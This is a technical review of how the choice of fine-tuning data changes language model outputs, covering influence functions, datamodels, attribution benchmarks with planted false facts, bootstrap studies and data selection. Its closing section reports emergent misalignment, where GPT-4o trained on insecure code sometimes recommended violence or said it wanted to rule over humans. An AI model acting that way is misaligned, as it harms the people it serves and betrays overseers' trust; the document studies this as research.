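Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\ell(e_i;\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ examples, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)=0$. Now give one example $e$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, satisfies

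$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(e;\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the new minimum lies close to the old one. The first term is then approximately $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ at $\hat\theta$. In the second term, one can use the old weights without much error. This gives

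$$\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(e;\hat\theta)$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. For any output $f$ that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the log probability of a label, the estimated change is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-e})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(e;\hat\theta)$$

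The last factor is the example's push on the weights, and $\nabla f$ measures how strongly each weight affects this output. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other examples. Where the other examples hardly constrain the weights, the loss is nearly flat, so removing one example can move the weights a long way.

The simplest case is a model with one weight that estimates an average, with loss $\frac12(\theta-e)^2$ on each example $e$. The best weight, $\hat\theta$, is the mean of the examples, and $H=1$. The formula predicts that removing $e$ moves the mean by $(\hat\theta-e)/n$, while the exact change is $(\hat\theta-e)/(n-1)$. With 500 examples, the estimate is only 0.2 percent too small. But if the researcher removes half the examples, adding up the individual estimates gives only half the true change. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order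 Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that this kind of approximation can be inaccurate when a whole group is removed, and they add a second-order term to improve it.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Logistic regression meets these conditions. When Koh and Liang removed images of handwritten digits one at a time and retrained a logistic regression, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. A fine-tuned language model does not meet the conditions, because its loss is not convex and researchers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since it has $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights.

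Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the assumption about the minimum. Their method, MAGIC, computes how the output changes with each $w_i$ by working back through every step of the actual training run. To test it, they instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and repeated the tuning without random sets of 1 percent of the examples. MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the losses after retraining, while earlier methods' predictions were no better than guessing.

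This shows that the effect of a small change in the data can be highly predictable. To get this result, Ilyas and Engstrom held the initial weights and the order of the examples fixed, and they needed a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the $w_i$. A 1 percent cut also changes the data much less than drawing a new subset does. Two random sets of 500 from the same 5,000 abstracts share only 50 on average.

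### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

A datamodel learns the effects of examples by experiment. The researcher draws many random subsets from the pool, trains a model on each, and records one output, such as the probability of "yes" for a particular abstract. A linear regression then predicts that output from the list of examples in the subset:

$$\hat f(S)=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i\,\mathbb{I}[e_i\in S]$$

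If $\beta_{17}=0.03$, including example 17 raises the predicted probability by three percentage points, whatever else is in the subset. *Datamodels* (2022) tested such predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and found that they matched the true outputs almost perfectly on new subsets. Each true output was an average over 100 models trained on the same subset, which cancelled out most of the training randomness.

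A study that trains a single model gets no such averaging. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts. Written with the training randomness $R$, the split is

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[(\hat f(S)-f(S,R))^2\right]=\left(\hat f(S)-\mathbb{E}_R[f(S,R)]\right)^2+\text{Var}_R\left[f(S,R)\right]$$

A better datamodel can shrink only the squared term on the right. The variance comes from randomness in training, which no one can predict from the data.

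The linear datamodeling score tests how well a method predicts the effect of changing the subset:

1. Train models on a number of random subsets and record each model's loss on a test input.
2. Predict the loss for each subset by adding up the method's scores for the examples in it.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the recorded losses.
4. Repeat for many test inputs and average the results.

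A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order for every input, and 0 means its order is no better than random. Because the score uses ranks, a method can order the subsets correctly and still get the size of the changes wrong.

The score also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, which can fail when examples overlap. Suppose a model can learn from either of two abstracts that random forests count as machine learning. Removing one changes nothing, because the other remains, but removing both may flip a label. Adding their separate effects gives zero, which misses this joint effect.

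### Results for language models

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to predict the effects of subsets without retraining. They train small add-ons to a fixed model, each of which imitates the effect of training on one subset. They then work out individual effects from these, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for any one prediction. Their linear datamodeling scores for Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on four instruction datasets, include the following:

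| Method | What it compares or learns | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | text embeddings | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| LESS | gradients | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| AirRep | a trained scoring model | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| STRIDE | simulated training on subsets | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

These are weak correlations. On the first three datasets, the similarity of two texts is almost useless for predicting whether training on one affects the model's loss on the other. The SafeRLHF scores are higher but come from only five subsets, compared with 100 for the others. For pretraining data, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.18 on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. MAGIC's score of 0.97 was obtained with different models, data and treatment of training randomness, so the gap between it and these figures does not reflect only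 the quality of the methods.

A more direct test is to remove the examples that a method ranks highest and retrain. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this with planted errors. They fine-tuned models on 5,473 factual statements, after replacing the correct answer with a wrong one in half the relevant examples for 20 entities. One example taught the model that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. A model trained on such data also answered "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died.

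They kept the test prompts for which a model gave the planted answer in all five of its attempts, so the rate of planted answers started at 100 percent. They then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, at most 200 in all, and retrained. The share of planted answers that remained depended on how the researchers had ranked the examples:

| Ranking method | Pythia-1B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
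|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.273 |
| Rep Sim (similar internal representations) | 0.133 | 0.283 | 0.202 |
| Grad Dot (dot product of gradients) | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.325 |
| Grad Sim (cosine of gradients) | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.010 |

Most of these answers thus changed after the removal of less than 4 percent of the data. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the removed examples, because Jiao and colleagues chose prompts on which one particular model always gave the planted answer, and another training run might have lost some of those answers anyway. They did not report the effect of removing ten random examples per entity, which would have shown how large that part was. The comparison between methods is more informative. For Llama3.1-8B, removing ten examples per entity lowered the rate to 32.5 percent with one choice of examples and to 1 percent with another.

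Average scores can hide such changes. In another part of *DATE-LM*, a Llama3 8B model scored 60.9, 59.4 and 60.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when trained on three different random selections of instruction data. Several attribution methods selected data that led to no better scores than these random selections, and no method did best on every task.

Attribution methods can miss the training examples that matter, so low scores do not prove that outputs depend little on particular examples. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that a method called TRAK placed at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole document diluted it.

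Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the top-scoring tokens raised this share by 35 to 72 percentage points for six other methods. The log-odds loss also helped on a benchmark of real facts. When Yu and colleagues used it in TRAK, removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, and retrained the model, accuracy dropped by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent for the standard version of TRAK. The model had depended on particular documents, and the standard version missed many of them.

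### Many solutions fit the same examples

A large model has far more weights than a small training set can determine. For example, a model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, and compute $ax_1+bx_2$. The correct value of both weights is 0.5, and both start at zero. One researcher trains the model on the input (1, 1) with the correct output 1, and another trains it on (2, 1) with the correct output 1.5. Gradient descent moves the weights only in the direction of the input, so the first model ends at (0.5, 0.5) and the second at (0.6, 0.3). Both fit their data perfectly, but for the new input (0, 1) the first predicts 0.5 and the second 0.3.

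The starting weights also affect the result. If the first researcher had started from weights of 0 and 0.4, the model would have ended at (0.3, 0.7) and predicted 0.7. The example determines only the sum of the weights, so their difference stays as it was in the base model. Changing the weights without changing their sum leaves the loss the same, so the Hessian has no inverse and the influence formula can't be used. Practical methods usually add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible.

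Many different changes to a model's billions of weights can fit the same 500 abstracts equally well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) compared models fine-tuned from the same base model, on the same data and to the same training loss, but with different learning rates. The models trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the base model. Models that fit the training examples equally well can therefore behave differently on other inputs.

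Pretraining makes the result of training less sensitive to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. In a small image network with random initial weights, changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. In some experiments, the change imitated one extra training step on a random batch, which resembles a small change in the data. They mostly compared the copies by measuring how much the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. This shows whether the networks found separate solutions, but not how differently they would write.

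### Longer pretraining can increase sensitivity

More pretraining does not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from three stages of pretraining, and on two of five language tasks, the copies from the latest stage differed most from one another by this measure.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related effect in OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They instruction-tuned one version pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and another pretrained on 3 trillion. The second was the better base model, but after fine-tuning it did about 3 percent worse than the first on a test of following instructions and 2 percent worse on a set of science questions, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

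To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on web text. The noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained on more tokens, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. They call this progressive sensitivity.

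If a model pretrained for longer is more sensitive to any change in its weights, then fine-tuning it on a different subset should also change its outputs more. This is an inference, because Springer and colleagues used perplexity and benchmark scores to compare each fine-tuned model with its own base model. They did not compare models trained on different subsets or the texts that models write. They also saw no overtraining effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

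Rofin and colleagues link the effect to the learning rate in pretraining, which developers usually lower towards the end. In SmolLM3-3B, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. The loss of general abilities in fine-tuning grew at the same point. This is a correlation, found mostly in models with one to three billion parameters, and they do not claim to have proved the cause.

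The pretraining method matters as well as the number of pretraining tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a method designed to reduce this sensitivity led to 80 percent less forgetting after fine-tuning on computer code, at the same fine-tuning loss. Researchers who start from a released model cannot change its pretraining, but they can choose how to fine-tune it. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found less damage when fine-tuning moved gradually from the pretraining data to the new examples, or mixed in some pretraining data throughout.

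## How far do outputs move when the subset is drawn at random?

Few studies fine-tune models on several random subsets of one pool and compare the texts the models write. The closest studies mostly compare average scores instead. The most detailed example is from labour economics.

### Twelve resampled training sets

In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) predict a worker's next job from the worker's earlier ones. Their data come from three US surveys that follow people for years: the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), with 31,056 workers, and two cohorts of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY79 and NLSY97), with 12,479 and 8,984 workers. They wrote each worker's record as a résumé-like text, with details such as gender, ethnicity and region and a row for each survey year. They then fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 70 percent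 of the workers, using full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, and tested the models on another 20 percent.

To predict a worker's job in 1989, they cut the text off where that job would appear and compute the probability that each job title comes next, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They score a model by its perplexity over whole job titles instead of single tokens. Lower is better, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all 335 occupations would score 335. On the PSID test workers, the 7B model scored 362 before fine-tuning, partly because it gave probability to phrases that are not valid job titles. Fine-tuning lowered its score to 8.36.

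The training-set bootstrap simulates drawing a new sample of workers. The researcher draws $n$ workers with replacement from a pool of $n$, so some workers appear several times and others not at all. Athey and colleagues pooled the training workers from all three surveys, about 37,000 people, and made 12 resampled training sets. They fine-tuned a 7B model on each and scored all 12 models on the same test workers. They also fine-tuned a 7B and a 13B model on only the PSID workers in each resampled set.

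| Model and training data | Test workers | Mean perplexity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all three surveys | PSID | 8.373 | 0.051 |
| 7B, all three surveys | NLSY79 | 8.486 | 0.058 |
| 7B, all three surveys | NLSY97 | 6.358 | 0.020 |
| 7B, PSID only | PSID | 8.492 | 0.034 |
| 13B, PSID only | PSID | 8.458 | 0.021 |
| Gap between 7B and 13B, PSID only | PSID | 0.034 | 0.029 |

The standard error is the standard deviation across the 12 runs, so it describes how far off a result from a single training set could be. The choice of workers has little effect on the scores, since the standard error of 0.051 is 0.6 percent of the perplexity of 8.373. A model with that perplexity gives the actual next job a typical (geometric mean) probability of 11.94 percent, and raising the perplexity by one standard error lowers that to 11.87 percent.

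### Why a gap can be uncertain when the scores are stable

The gap between the 7B and 13B models is only slightly larger than its standard error. The two models make nearly equally good predictions, so subtracting one score from the other removes almost everything they have in common and leaves 0.034. The variation from training does not shrink to match. For two scores $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{SD}(a-b)=\sqrt{\text{Var}(a)+\text{Var}(b)-2\,\text{Cov}(a,b)}$$

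If the two scores varied independently, the standard error of the gap between them would be $\sqrt{0.034^2+0.021^2}$, or 0.040. It is actually 0.029, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Each pair of models learned from the same resampled workers, so a training set that was unhelpful to one model tended to be unhelpful to the other, but only part of the variation cancelled out when one score was subtracted from the other.

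If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the smaller model would come out ahead in about 12 percent of such pairs. The average over all 12 pairs, with a standard error of about 0.008 for resamples of this pool, is more precise than the single gap a study gets if it trains each model once.

The usual error bars would not have shown this problem. In their main results, Athey and colleagues resample the test workers but keep the trained models fixed. For the PSID, this gives a standard error of about 0.13 for each model's perplexity, which is larger than the error from training. The standard error for the gap between the models is only 0.012, because test workers whose careers are hard to predict raise both models' perplexity, and most of that effect cancels out. In a version without birth years, the 13B model led by 0.045, which is almost four of these standard errors but just over one standard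 error from the training-set bootstrap.

One of the paper's conclusions is that more data can make up for a smaller model. On the PSID test workers, a 7B model trained on all three surveys had a perplexity 0.057 lower than a 13B model trained on the PSID alone, with a test-set standard error of 0.014. The training-set bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.055 for this comparison, and Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is not statistically significant when both sources of error are counted. The 7B model's lead of 0.132 on NLSY97 is probably too large to be due to sampling variation, since its perplexity there varied by only 0.020, although they did not bootstrap the 13B model on that survey. Sampling variation is also too small to explain larger effects, such as the 0.647 rise in PSID perplexity when they replaced the job titles with arbitrary codes like "job_045".

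### What the bootstrap measured

The 12 runs differed in the order of their examples as well as in their workers, because Together AI's fine-tuning service shuffles the examples in every run and did not let users fix the random seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats each retrained model's output as the subset's average effect plus noise from the training run. One run per subset is not enough to separate the workers' contribution to the 0.051 from this noise, so the figure is best read as a rough upper limit on the effect of the workers alone. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 runs. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation is 0.036 to 0.087.

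A resampled training set also differs from a fresh sample of workers. It contains only about 63 percent of the workers in the pool, some of them repeatedly. Athey and colleagues trained one model on the full pool and others on random parts of it, without repeats, and tested them on the PSID workers:

| Training data | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 20% of the pool | 8.774 |
| 40% of the pool | 8.386 |
| 60% of the pool | 8.256 |
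| 80% of the pool | 8.151 |
| Full pool | 8.082 |
| Resampled sets, mean of 12 | 8.373 |

The resampled sets did about as well as 40 percent of the pool, so the repeated workers seem to have added little or even done some harm. The mean of 8.373 therefore understates how well the full pool performs, and the bootstrap is useful mainly for its spread, which also helps in judging the differences between the other rows. Going from 20 to 40 percent of the pool improved perplexity by 0.388, far more than chance would explain, while going from 80 to 100 percent improved it by 0.069, not much more than the standard error of a single run.

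Athey and colleagues bootstrapped the gap between the two model sizes for only one survey because the method took too much computation to use throughout. They reported test-set errors elsewhere and treated marginally significant results with caution. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, and the size of these errors may not carry over to current models.

### Does the variation shrink as subsets grow?

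Large random subsets of the same pool resemble each other closely in most respects. Suppose that 30 percent of the 5,000 abstracts in the earlier example are about economics. In a random subset of $n$ out of $N$ abstracts, the share of economics has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

With random subsets of 500 abstracts, the standard deviation of the economics share is 1.9 percentage points, so 95 percent of subsets would contain between 26 and 34 percent economics. With 50 abstracts the range is 17 to 43 percent. The calculation allows for overlap between subsets, so the standard deviation falls to zero when the subset is the whole pool.

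A random subset is more likely to miss rare features than common ones. If only ten of the 5,000 abstracts use some unusual term for machine learning, about 35 percent of random subsets of 500 will contain none of them. This would barely change a model's average score, but it might change the model's labels for abstracts that use the term.

Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, tested how results vary with subset size. They trained a stripped-down version of GPT-2, with 2.4 million trainable parameters, on random subsets of a collection of news articles. For each size they used five seeds and measured the results after one pass through the data. These are some of the sizes, in sequences of 1,024 tokens:

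| Sequences | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 76,320 | 4,973 | 6.5% | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 3,683 | 80 | 2.2% | 0.02 |
| 2,048 | 2,203 | 178 | 8.1% | 0.08 |
| 8,192 | 1,336 | 86 | 6.4% | 0.06 |
| 65,536 | 567 | 16 | 2.8% | 0.03 |

They conclude that variability "decreases rapidly with increasing subset size". The standard deviation of perplexity fell about 300-fold, but mostly because perplexity itself fell 135-fold. Relative to the mean, the spread fell unevenly from 6.5 to 2.8 percent. The standard deviation of the loss fell similarly, from 0.07 to 0.03, because a change of 0.01 in the loss changes perplexity by about 1 percent. If it had shrunk with the square root of the number of examples, 512 times as much data would have cut it to 0.003.

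Even this modest decline is hard to interpret. The largest subsets in the table contain half the available training data, so any two of them share about half their sequences. The models trained on 128 sequences took only eight training steps. Standard deviations from five runs are also imprecise, which may explain why they fluctuate. The model started with pretrained word embeddings but learned everything else from scratch, so this was not ordinary fine-tuning. The study gives better evidence that larger subsets resemble each other than that the models trained on them do. Subsets of 4,096 or more sequences had almost the same token frequencies as the full collection, but the loss still varied by 0.03 to 0.06.

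Researchers who label their own data usually work with much smaller sets. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) uses the term *label selection* for choosing which examples to annotate from a larger unlabelled pool, as the researcher with 5,000 abstracts must do. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) reports that label selection and the split into training, validation and test sets both mattered for most of the models and datasets it covers. How much the data order and initial weights mattered in fine-tuning depended on the dataset and the model.

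### A decision based on ten examples

A small sample can also affect a model indirectly, by influencing how the researcher builds the training set. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, consider a researcher who has questions and must choose among several other models and prompts to generate the training answers. On one test of using software tools, a Qwen model scored 45.7 percent after training on one set of answers and 33.9 percent after training on another.

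Ren and colleagues rank the options by having each one answer a few questions. They measure how probable the model that will be fine-tuned finds these answers after it has seen an example of its own style, and they choose the option whose answers it finds most probable. To check the method's stability, they repeated the ranking with three separate groups of ten examples. They report the rank correlation with the order that actual training produced, and the accuracy of models trained with the chosen option:

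| Model | Rank correlation, three groups of ten | Accuracy (%), three groups of ten | Rank correlation, first 50 | Accuracy (%), first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.396, 0.310, 0.257 | 58.3, 58.4, 57.0 | 0.412 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 | 0.331, 0.393, 0.077 | 64.4, 65.0, 64.2 | 0.344 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.363, 0.472, 0.327 | 71.4, 71.1, 71.8 | 0.494 | 72.3 |

For Llama 3, one group of ten produced a ranking that was barely better than random, but average accuracy never moved by more than 1.4 points within a model. The ranking can change a lot with little effect on the average if the options near the top perform about equally well. The training answers, and therefore the resulting model's style, could still be quite different.

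Ren and colleagues recommend larger samples, and the first 50 examples did at least as well as most groups of ten. However, the comparison includes only one sample of 50 and one of 100 for each model, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would vary between samples of those sizes.

### Random subsets against selected ones

Research on data selection provides indirect evidence because it compares small subsets chosen to train better models with random ones. If careful selection rarely beats a random draw, average scores probably do not depend much on the qualities the methods select for.

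*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares a selected subset with a random one. The goal was to teach a model to reason in Greek, and 62,562 worked examples were available. One model was trained on the 15,607 examples that scored highest for signs of real reasoning, such as backtracking and checking. Another was trained on the same number of examples drawn at random.

| Training examples | Average score |
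|---|---|
| All 62,562 | 69.5 |
| 15,607 with the highest reasoning scores | 69.5 |
| 15,607 drawn at random | 69.0 |

The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than two points. The near-tie is weak evidence of stability, though, because they made only one random draw and trained one model on it. In the same study, changing only the random seed moved the score of one configuration by 7.7 points. With that much noise, the three scores could be nearly equal even if the choice of examples made a difference of several points.

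Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, made a much broader comparison. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to 10,000 examples from each of four instruction pools, which held between 15,000 and 196,000 examples. They tested four selection methods. The first has GPT-3.5 grade every example, the second takes the examples with the longest responses, and the third, Cherry, picks examples that are difficult for a partly trained model. The fourth, DEITA, combines a quality score with a check that the examples are not too similar. For the baseline, they drew three random subsets per setting.

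Across more than 60 configurations, no method consistently beat random selection. DEITA did on one of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval, but its advantage shrank when the subset grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On Dolly, the smallest pool, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Random subsets did worst on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but were competitive when Diddee and Ippolito averaged over seven tasks.

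They also removed every example that any of the four methods had rated highly, then drew random subsets from the rest. In most comparisons, models trained on these subsets did worse than all the others. The choice of examples can therefore affect average scores, at least when a rule systematically excludes some kinds. A plain random draw is unlikely to exclude a kind of example by accident unless that kind is rare.

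The results also depended on the type of fine-tuning. Diddee and Ippolito repeated the training with LoRA and found no visible correlation between a training set's score under LoRA and its score under full fine-tuning on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A researcher who uses LoRA to save compute when choosing a subset may therefore choose the wrong one for full fine-tuning.

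Other studies of data selection often report less about random draws. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a single training run for each model in its main experiments. Three further runs with different seeds on one dataset gave similar averages, but they do not show how much the comparison would change with another random subset as the baseline.

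Two studies report larger differences in results between randomly chosen training sets, but the sets do not appear to be plain random draws from one pool. *Instruction Mining* (2023) lists the loss after training on each of 129 randomly selected subsets. In a group of twelve, the loss ranges from 0.960 to 1.048, a 9 percent difference in perplexity. The average input length in these subsets varies fourfold, so they probably contain different mixtures of sources. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search that picks its next data recipe, a procedure for building a training set, at random. Over 25 evaluations, it reports "large drops after apparently strong evaluations". Two recipes can produce sets that differ far more than two random draws do.

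### Average scores and individual outputs

These averages don't show whether the models gave the same answers. Suppose one of the LABOR-LLM models gives a nurse's actual next job twice the probability that another model does, and gives a cashier's actual next job half the probability. The two differences cancel exactly in the perplexity. Over 61,772 test observations, many such differences could cancel and leave the perplexities 0.05 apart. They matter to a researcher who uses the prediction for a particular worker, though not to one who only wants to know how well the method predicts careers overall.

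Industry practitioners call changes in individual predictions from one version of a model to the next churn, and Eaton and colleagues point out that churn without a gain in accuracy can needlessly disrupt systems built around the earlier model. Averages over training runs can hide changes too. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) identifies training examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement across runs without necessarily changing its mean. Removing such an example might make a consistent answer vary from run to run.

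Of these studies, *Chasing Random* comes closest to comparing generated text. For AlpacaEval, Diddee and Ippolito gave 300 prompts to a model trained on a selected subset and to models trained on random subsets of the same size from the same pool. GPT-4 Turbo then judged which of two responses was better, with a correction for length. This measures preference, so a result of 50 percent could mean that the two models wrote nearly the same responses or very different ones of equal quality. Diddee and Ippolito also did not report comparing the models trained on random subsets with each other, although they had three for each setting.

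Fauber (2024), in *Pretrained Generative Language Models as General Learning Frameworks for Sequence-Based Tasks*, fine-tuned small models to translate a molecule's structure, written as a string of characters, into its chemical name. Fauber repeated the training with three seeds and found at most 2 percent variation in exact match, edit distance and BLEU scores, but did not report repeating it with different random subsets of the same size. The study had nearly everything needed to test the effect of the subset directly: a pool of about 24 million examples, some training runs that took only minutes, and short outputs that a program could compare with those measures.

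The scores also compare each output with the correct name, not with another model's output. Fauber's best model got 71 percent of the names exactly right. Two models with that score could disagree on up to 58 percent of the names.

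## What happens when the subsets differ in content?

Two random subsets of one pool differ only by chance. Training sets can also differ because they come from different people, sources or subjects. If one researcher labels economics abstracts and another labels computational biology abstracts, their models learn from different kinds of text. Labelling more abstracts from the same two fields will not make the models alike.

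Let $\mu_P$ be the average result of models trained on samples from source $P$, and let $\varepsilon_P$ be the amount by which one sample's result differs from that average. For samples from two sources,

$$f(S_P)-f(S_Q)=(\mu_P-\mu_Q)+(\varepsilon_P-\varepsilon_Q)$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are sampling noise, which usually shrinks as samples grow. For random subsets of one pool, $\mu_P-\mu_Q$ is zero and only the noise remains. A training-set bootstrap estimates the noise, but it redraws examples from a single source, so it cannot measure a difference between sources.

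Such a difference can produce a false finding. Suppose 250 training abstracts use machine learning, 90 percent of them from biology, and 250 do not, 90 percent of them from economics. A model that answers "yes" to every biology abstract and "no" to every economics abstract would be right 90 percent of the time, both on these and on test abstracts with the same mixture. In a collection where half the abstracts in each field use machine learning, its answers would wrongly suggest that all of the biology abstracts do and none of the economics abstracts do.

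### Training data from one group

*On Measurement Validity and Language Models* (Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a classifier trained on biased data learns how certain groups write instead of the concept the researcher wants to measure, and how much this reduces validity in practice. The study compared three types of classifier on four datasets, with nine ways of dividing the texts into groups. All three types picked up such patterns, but the effect on validity was "surprisingly small".

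Models that received an instruction with each text were more robust. One of them, BERT-NLI, classifies whether a statement follows from a text. Training it on biased data lowered its macro F1 by 0.4 percent on average. F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" labels that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the categories. The probability of an error rose by 0.8 percent on groups missing from the training data. The instruction may help because it states the concept, so the model relies less on the examples to infer it.

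If the 0.8 is in percentage points, and every extra error turned a "yes" into a "no" for one group, the comparison between two groups would be off by 0.8 points. With 10,000 texts per group and shares near one half, the ordinary standard error of that comparison is already 0.7 points. However, the error in one of the nine groupings could be larger than the average, and these models were classifiers choosing among fixed labels rather than writing text.

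### Fingerprints of a dataset

A model's training data can be recognisable in the text it writes freely. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) examines public pretraining datasets, all built from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages, with similar but not identical filters. A small language model trained to tell three of them apart (C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb) identified the source of a single text 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

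To find out which features let the classifier tell C4 texts from FineWeb texts, the researchers altered the texts and trained the classifier again. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Reworded by GPT-4o-mini, sentence by sentence | 83.2% |
| Reworded more freely | 79.5% |
| Reworded with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Original wording, formatting removed | 72.4% |
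| Word counts only | 63.5% |
| Original, judged by two machine learning researchers | 63% |

Formatting matters a good deal, but no single feature explains the result.

Mansour and Heckel then took three models, each pretrained on a different one of these datasets, and generated 8,192 texts from each, starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15 percent of the generated texts to the right dataset, almost the same as the 89.76 percent for the original texts. The three models also differ in size and developer, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because the classifier was not trained on any model's output and could only recognise features of the data.

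That experiment concerns pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. To test fine-tuning, Mansour and Heckel trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts. A stronger classifier distinguished Qwen's answers from GPT-4o's with 97.4 percent accuracy before the fine-tuning and 79.8 percent after it. The fine-tuned model therefore wrote more like GPT-4o, but its answers were still fairly easy to recognise.

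A fingerprint is much harder to detect when two training sets mix the same sources in slightly different proportions. For example, one random subset of the 5,000 abstracts might contain 28 percent economics and another 32 percent. Someone who could identify the field of every abstract would still guess its subset correctly only 52 percent of the time. High accuracy on datasets built with different filters therefore does not mean that random subsets leave recognisable fingerprints.

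Mixing sources can also make a model less dependent on one of them. A small model that Mansour and Heckel trained only on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on new C4 texts and 54.8 on texts from another dataset, DCLM-Baseline. When they trained a model on the same amount of data spread equally over seven datasets, the perplexities were 32.8 and 33.4.

### Emergent misalignment

A fingerprint mostly concerns how a model writes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training data can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. When asked about other things, the model sometimes recommended violence or wrote that it wanted to rule over humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

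Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the reported rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5 percent of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2 percent after training on secure code. The two models' scores on a 100-point alignment scale differed by 32 points for "What is your wish?" and by less than 3 for "I feel bored".

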